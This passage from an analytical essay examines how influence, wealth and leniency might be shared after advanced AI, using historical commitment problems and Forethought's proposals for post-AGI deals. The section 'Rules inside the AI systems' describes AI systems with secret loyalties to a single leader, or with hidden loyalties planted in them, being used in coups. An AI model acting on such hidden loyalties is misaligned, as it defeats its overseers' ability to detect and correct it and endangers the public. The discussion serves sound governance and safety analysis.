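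In the comments on the same page, a reader argued that equal weight could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. If the aim is cooperation, the reader suggested, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to fight. Equal weight would take influence from "almost every researcher, investor, and regulator", the people best able to resist. If 10,000 people now held half of all influence over advanced AI, equal weight among eight billion would cut each one's share by a factor of 400,000. The reader also denied that "everyone alive" is the obvious boundary, since a rich person might find it just as natural to weight people by their present influence.

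Yudkowsky doubted that his answer would satisfy the reader, and pointed to the sections he had added on selfish majorities and on why everyone counts. The contributors' veto is only a partial answer, because it lets a researcher block a future she hates but not obtain one she wants. A better answer is that powerful people are rivals, and each would prefer a formula that favoured himself. Unequal shares would require them to negotiate thousands of different weights, while equal shares need only one rule. Many would also accept less power if it were secure. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

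Still, powerful people have rarely ended a negotiation by giving all of humanity equal weight, so the objection is reasonable as a prediction of their behavior, even if it is a poor moral argument.

Another option is to extrapolate the values of a selected group, such as winners of the scientific Nobel prizes. Studying eight billion minds might be impractical for an AI, and a small group of similar people would probably agree on more. If their values were better than average, the future might be better for everyone, and some would call the loss of a vote trivial by comparison.

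A random sample would solve the practical problem without anyone having to choose the best people. Extrapolation already supplies knowledge and intelligence, so laureates would add much only if they were kinder than other people, and there is little reason to think that great physicists are. A small, similar group might also share a blind spot. Yudkowsky's main objection is that somebody has to define wisdom and kindness. He calls it "taking over the world by proxy" if the programmers do this, and they would probably define wisdom in a way that favored people who agreed with them about AI.

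Equality is dangerous, though, if it means that everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator by lottery when negotiations over the future fail. Suppose 1% of people truly want to put everyone else in hell, the rest would choose heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, the expected value for the rest is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore give the cruel 1% everything in return for being left alone.

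Yudkowsky credits this argument to Thomas Cederborg and accepts that it rules out such a lottery as the starting point. The problem is less far-fetched given the surveys in which more than a tenth of people seemed to want endless pain for evildoers, although those people might change their minds on reflection. An equal say should therefore start from a rule that nobody may use their share to torture others.

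### A minimum, an equal share and a bonus

Wealth is easier to share than influence because AI may greatly increase the total amount of wealth. A guaranteed minimum would give everyone enough to live well and let the rest go to whoever owned or won it. An equal share would give everyone the same amount. A contributor bonus would give everyone something and give the builders more.

The minimum could be generous at little cost. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold from its 2017 level. They think that, at that point, it matters more that the rich give something than whether they give 1% or 10%.

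Equal shares also have supporters. The Future of Life Institute describes the Windfall Trust, a proposed fund in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share. *The Intelligence Dividend*, a proposal posted online, would have AI companies pay into a fund that gave everyone the same dividend. It argues that people will defend a fund they all own.

To see what a bonus would cost, imagine 100 people who each own $10,000. Ten of them help build advanced AI, and total wealth grows a thousandfold, from $1 million to $1 billion. A common simplification in economics is that each doubling of a person's wealth does them about the same amount of good. On that assumption, the last column measures how much better off the other 90 become.

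| Rule | Each of the 90 others | Each of the 10 contributors | Doublings for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: everyone splits 5%, contributors take the rest | $500,000 | $95.5 million | 5.6 |
| Equal shares | $10 million | $10 million | 10.0 |
| Double share for contributors | $9.1 million | $18.2 million | 9.8 |
| Tenfold share for contributors | $5.3 million | $52.6 million | 9.0 |

A tenfold bonus takes almost half of what the others would have had, but they lose only one of the ten doublings in their wealth. They are still more than 500 times richer than before, so it would be foolish of them to start a war over the bonus.

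That doesn't make the bonus a good idea. By the same measure, the ten contributors together gain 24 doublings, while the other 90 together lose 83. A bonus that people knew about in advance might make up for this by encouraging more work, but a tenfold bonus would have to increase the total by 90% for the others to break even. A bonus invented afterwards would encourage nobody, just as Roko's imagined AI would gain nothing by punishing people once it existed. Most builders will also have already received salaries and company shares.

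In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by eight votes to one, an Alaskan scheme that paid residents more the longer they had lived in the state. Alaska had decided in 1980 to share part of its oil income among its adult residents, giving each $50 for every year they had lived there since it became a state in 1959. A newcomer would get $50 and the longest-standing residents $1,050. The majority held that rewarding citizens for past contributions was not a legitimate purpose. They reasoned that if Alaska could do this, it could also base university fees or government jobs on length of residence, and so divide its citizens into permanent classes. They also quoted a state legislator who had pointed out that Alaska could not have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

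The ruling doesn't forbid every reward for service, since governments still pay pensions to veterans. Years of residence were also a crude measure of what people had contributed. But a new order might well use equally crude measures, such as having worked for a particular company before a certain date.

Compensation for harm is a better reason for unequal shares. When Latvia privatised state property after communism, it issued some certificates for length of residence and others to people it recognised as politically repressed, according to the law published on Likumi.lv. A new order could likewise pay more to someone injured by a faulty medical AI, whatever she thought of AI.

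The argument for tolerating a bonus in money doesn't apply to votes, because growth doesn't create more influence to share. Doubling everyone's votes would leave each person's influence unchanged. If the ten contributors had ten votes each and the other 90 people had one each, the contributors would hold 100 of 190 votes, or 53%. They could then outvote the others on everything, even though the same rule applied to money left the others 500 times richer.

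Votes could also matter more than they do now. According to Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants democratic processes to decide what values superintelligent AIs should have, because a handful of these systems would control almost everything.

Status has the same problem, since one person can rise in rank only if somebody else falls. A medal for a few builders would do little harm. But if builders and their descendants had first claim on the best land and the highest posts, everyone else would permanently rank below them, however rich they became.

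People can also use money to gain votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if digital minds could vote, rich people could pay to create copies that voted as they did. One remedy they suggest is requiring anyone who makes a copy to split their vote with it. Without a rule like this, a bonus paid only in money could still leave the contributors in control.

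## Whether a far stronger winner would keep its promises

Capped sentences, amnesties and equal shares would protect nobody if the new order could withdraw them once it had won. Suppose a coalition of builders asks a rival state to stop sabotaging its data centers, and promises in return never to prosecute the officials responsible. The rival's cooperation is worth 10 units to the builders. They would lose 1 unit by sparing the officials, because their own supporters want revenge. Both sides would gain from the bargain. But after the victory, the builders will already have the 10 units, and they can avoid losing the 1 by prosecuting anyway. If the rival foresees this, it refuses the offer and continues the sabotage.

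Political scientists say a winner has a commitment problem when nobody could make it keep its promises. Roko's imagined AI had the same problem with its threat. In ordinary politics, winners keep their promises largely because the people they made them to can still vote, strike, sue or fight.

A winner can keep a promise for a while after the other side loses the power to enforce it. In 1598 Henry IV of France ended decades of religious war by granting Protestants the right to worship in many places and to garrison dozens of fortified towns. The crown had taken away their military power by 1629, but they kept the right to worship until 1685. Louis XIV, a less tolerant king, gradually restricted that right and then revoked it altogether. The Protestants had nothing left to bargain with, and roughly 200,000 of them fled the country.

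### Secrets as insurance in Poland and Hungary

In 1989 the communist rulers of Poland and Hungary and their opponents voluntarily entered talks that led to the rulers giving up power. Nalepa's *Captured Commitments* (2010) describes the rulers as offering elections in exchange for promises of amnesty, which no institution could enforce afterwards. Nalepa's *Hostages and Skeletons in Poland, Hungary, and the Czech Republic* (2010) uses interviews with politicians to argue that punishment for past abuses was an issue in the talks. Yet the opposition parties that came to power mostly held back from punishing the former rulers for several years.

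Nalepa explains this in the book *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010) with a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper who has collected the ransom would be safer if he killed his victim, because she could identify him. She can promise to keep quiet, but he has no reason to believe her. Schelling's solution is for her to give him evidence of some serious crime of her own. He can then ruin her if she talks, so he can safely let her go. In Eastern Europe, the evidence was in the files of the secret police:

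1. The secret police had recruited informers inside the opposition.
2. The communists knew who these informers were, while opposition leaders did not even know how many there were.
3. A law that screened politicians would expose informers on both sides.
4. Opposition leaders who feared the worst about their own ranks therefore expected screening to hurt them.
5. So they kept their promise, and the communists could predict that they would.

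Suppose, for illustration, that screening would win an opposition party 10 seats by discrediting the communists, but cost it 4 seats for each of its own leaders whom the files exposed. A party with one informer among its leaders would gain 6 seats. If it believed it had five, it would expect to lose 10 and would keep the files closed. The communists therefore had good reason to exaggerate the number of informers among opposition leaders.

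Hungary offers some support for this. *Were the new parties swarming with former agents?* reports that Krisztián Ungváry, a historian of the secret police, believes the parties behind the change of regime had no interest in publishing the files. Iván Szabó, a minister in the first government after communism, said that about 30 members of the parliament elected in 1990 were certainly involved. That would be about one in 13, but nobody can check the figure, because officials destroyed or withheld so many files.

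In Poland the restraint eventually failed. Nalepa attributes the tougher screening law of 2006–07 to the Law and Justice party, whose leaders came from opposition groups with few informers and supposedly knew that their own ranks were clean. Szczerbiak (2014), in *Explaining patterns of lustration and communist security service file access*, doubts much of this. The direct evidence that opposition politicians made such calculations is 13 anonymised interviews, none of which Nalepa quotes. The new law also had broad support, including from Civic Platform, many of whose leaders came from the circles that negotiated in 1989. On Nalepa's theory, those circles had the most to fear from the files.

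Szczerbiak also gives a simpler explanation for the early restraint. Polish communists kept control of the army and security services until July 1990, and General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the former communist leader, was president until that December. Breaking a promise to people who still command an army is dangerous whether or not they hold embarrassing files. Fear of informers probably helped keep the peace, but it is hard to say how much.

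### After a decisive lead

A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, would remove most of these restraints. The loser would have no army worth fearing. Secrets would protect the loser only if the winner did not know how bad they were, could not seize them, and would suffer if they came out. But the winner could use an AI system that searches every archive to learn which of its own people had something to hide, and a ruler whom nobody can vote out or overthrow has much less to fear from a scandal.

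Restraint might last longest if the winner is a coalition. At least two people who could be called AI builders signed the 2026 statement against Anthropic, and many engineers have probably signed other warnings. A coalition that proposed to punish signers would have to punish some of its own members, who could resist for as long as the others needed them.

Keeping promises would also be cheap in a very rich world. Norway stayed democratic after oil made its government rich, and it shares the money fairly widely, but it was a settled democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The leaders of a new order that needed nobody might keep supporting their former opponents for a generation out of kindness or habit, but their successors might question whether to continue.

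### A bargain while both sides could lose

The best time to obtain a promise may be before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources now. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1.

The paper assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount to a power. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0. The gamble is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. A guaranteed 100 units are also worth 2, so a power should prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble. An equal split would give it 5,000 units.

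Two powers that each need 100 units to give up the gamble leave 9,800 units of gain to divide between them. More generally, a power whose chance of winning is *p* will insist on at least 10^(4*p*) units, and the other on at least 10^(4(1 − *p*)). The gain is whatever remains of the 10,000:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Gain from a deal |
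|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

A power that is almost sure to win gains less from agreeing to share, because it has little to insure itself against. Once its chance of winning passes about 92%, it would no longer accept an equal split.

Waiting reduces the gain on average. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the gain about 8,410 units, and next year's news is equally likely to move that chance to 70% or 90%. The gain would then be about 9,350 units at 70% or 6,020 at 90%, for an average of about 7,680. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

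The result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the two powers agree about the odds. If each believed it had a 95% chance of winning, their demands would total about 12,620 units when only 10,000 are available, and no deal would be possible. A ruler who valued the last unit as much as the first would also refuse a deal, because the gamble would be worth at least as much to him as an equal split.

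The same reasoning could apply to punishment. Builders and a rival state, each of which might end up at the other's mercy, could agree that neither will prosecute the other's citizens for lawful acts. A protest movement has less to offer because it has no realistic chance of gaining a decisive lead. It could get terms only if it could delay the builders or if somebody stronger insisted on including it.

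### Ways to make a deal last

A deal signed when two powers have even odds of winning must still hold once one of them could break it and take everything. Forethought suggests, among other things, that the two powers grow in step and each retaliate against small breaches by the other. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Cold War arms treaties relied on similar conditions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from cheating. Compliance may be harder to check with AI, because satellites can count missile silos but might not be able to tell a data center training a decisive AI system from any other.

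Each power could also hand some decisions to AI systems designed to uphold the agreement, even against their owner. These systems might automatically retaliate if the other side cheated, or damage their own side if their owner cheated. Each power would have to verify that the other's systems worked this way and had no hidden override. But an automatic system could mistake an accident for a breach and start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

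Alternatively, the powers could jointly build an outside enforcer, such as an AI-controlled military strong enough to deter either of them, but anyone who wanted to cheat would try to capture it. Forethought thinks jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to inspect, but nobody can yet verify an AI system's goals confidently enough for this. The powers could also merge some functions, as European Union members did with trade and, in many cases, currency, so that a breach would hurt whoever committed it.

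More modest deals would cover only certain resources or expire after, say, 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent would prove. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad deal. But whoever is stronger when the deal expires will dictate the next one, so both sides may race to be stronger by then.

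Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. A deal can be worth signing even if it will probably fail. If failure returned both powers to the gamble, then on the example's figures a deal with a one-in-ten chance of holding would be worth 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.17, slightly more than the 2 expected without a deal. But if one side slowed down while the other secretly cheated, the honest side would be worse off for having signed.

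### The objection that promises are cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, warned that powerful parties throughout history have often broken deals they had made earlier.

A race makes this worse because breaking a promise can help a developer win. Suppose two developers each promise to go slowly and, if they win, to share the future equally. If one of them hurries anyway, it wins four times out of five. The most likely winner has then already broken its promise to go slowly, and the loser has to rely on it to keep its promise to share. Even a sincere leader can't guarantee what a later leader will do.

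These are good reasons to distrust a bare promise from a future victor. But a promise made early can affect what people build before the victory. If a company has publicly promised to leave its critics alone, an employee asked to write software for tracking them can cite the promise as grounds to refuse, and can show it to a journalist. This protection lasts only while the company needs employees to do such work.

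### Rules inside the AI systems

Rulers who broke their word have always needed help, such as soldiers to make arrests and clerks to find addresses. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* examines how AI could let a small group seize power with fewer people's cooperation. AI systems might be loyal to a single leader, or have secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. Exclusive access to the best systems would make both dangers worse. A head of state could ask these systems how to place loyal AI in the army, and a chief executive could use them to hide loyalties in the company's other models. Opponents could lose their protection in a coup even if the original winners had meant to keep their word, because power would pass to someone who had promised nothing.

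Forethought recommends that developers write rules against assisting coups into their terms of service for governments and their model specifications, the documents that describe how their AI systems should behave. Some developers already publish rules on related abuses. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibits using its models for grave harms, including "persecution or mass surveillance", or for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

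Read literally, OpenAI's rule would stop a new order from using the company's models to cut off everyone who had signed a petition against AI. But officials would describe the measure as security or accountability, and the model would have to recognize that it still broke the rule. OpenAI also concedes that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

OpenAI's customers cannot override its most basic rules, which it calls "root" rules, but OpenAI can change them, because they come only from the *Model Spec* and its detailed policies, and the company keeps updating the document. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* made a similar point about an earlier version, in which whoever held the top level of authority could change the other rules. So the rules protect dissidents from OpenAI's customers much better than from OpenAI, or from a government that had taken control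 of it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its red lines as public commitments, so outsiders can notice if the company deletes one, though they might not notice if it trained a model to ignore one.

A stronger protection would require the consent of outsiders, perhaps a court and a foreign regulator, before anyone could retrain the systems that run prisons, police forces and armies. The outsiders would need to run their own tests on the systems, and they would need these powers before the new order became strong enough to refuse them.

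Another proposal is to build AI systems that obey the law instead of a person. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggested handing work to AI systems that follow the law and company rules, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. A law-abiding AI running a prison would refuse to hold anyone without a court order, no matter who told it to. The proposal also gives AI systems less room to impose their own views. OpenAI worries that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

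But rulers can change the law. An AI system that obeyed every new statute would have enforced both of Fujimori's amnesty laws in Peru, one of which forbade judges to question the other. AI systems would therefore have to put constitutional rights above ordinary statutes and follow independent courts when the two conflict. Even then, a ruler could pack the courts, and many countries' laws already allow the persecution of critics. Foreign opponents might have no rights under the new order's law, so the systems would also need a few fixed prohibitions, such as one on torture, that protected everyone.

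### Promises made too early

A rule that nobody can change is dangerous if the people who wrote it were wrong. Forethought treats this as the main objection to early deals. People would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to do so, and might later regret them even given what they knew at the time. Societies stop children from taking on debt for the same reason.

In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and did not understand share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Bystanders could lose their share of an AI windfall in the same way. Courts in most common-law countries would not enforce a sale of income from a contract that does not yet exist, so bystanders would have some protection until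 the payments begin.

Forethought suggests several safeguards:

- a test of whether people understand the deal they are making
- a limit on how much anyone can sign away, such as 10% of their eventual claim on future resources
- limits on what people may do with the resources they gain
- a way to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them

Letting a future judge or AI system cancel ill-conceived promises could bring back the original problem, because a winner who wanted to break a promise would only have to control the judge. To prevent this, the parties would have to choose the judge in advance and keep the winner from controlling it, which is about as hard as enforcing the deal directly.

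Early deals can also harm people who were not part of them. A treaty in which two governments divided all future resources, for example, would leave out most of humanity. Forethought argues that a voluntary agreement improves the prospects of everyone involved and hurts nobody else, which may be true when two people insure each other but is not true of such a treaty.

Making promises of leniency too early is much less dangerous than dividing wealth too early. A later generation might well regret that two governments were each given half the stars, but it is unlikely to regret a ban on torturing prisoners or punishing lawful dissent, and such a ban would use hardly any resources. The protections could therefore be permanent from the start, while agreements about resources could expire unless renewed.
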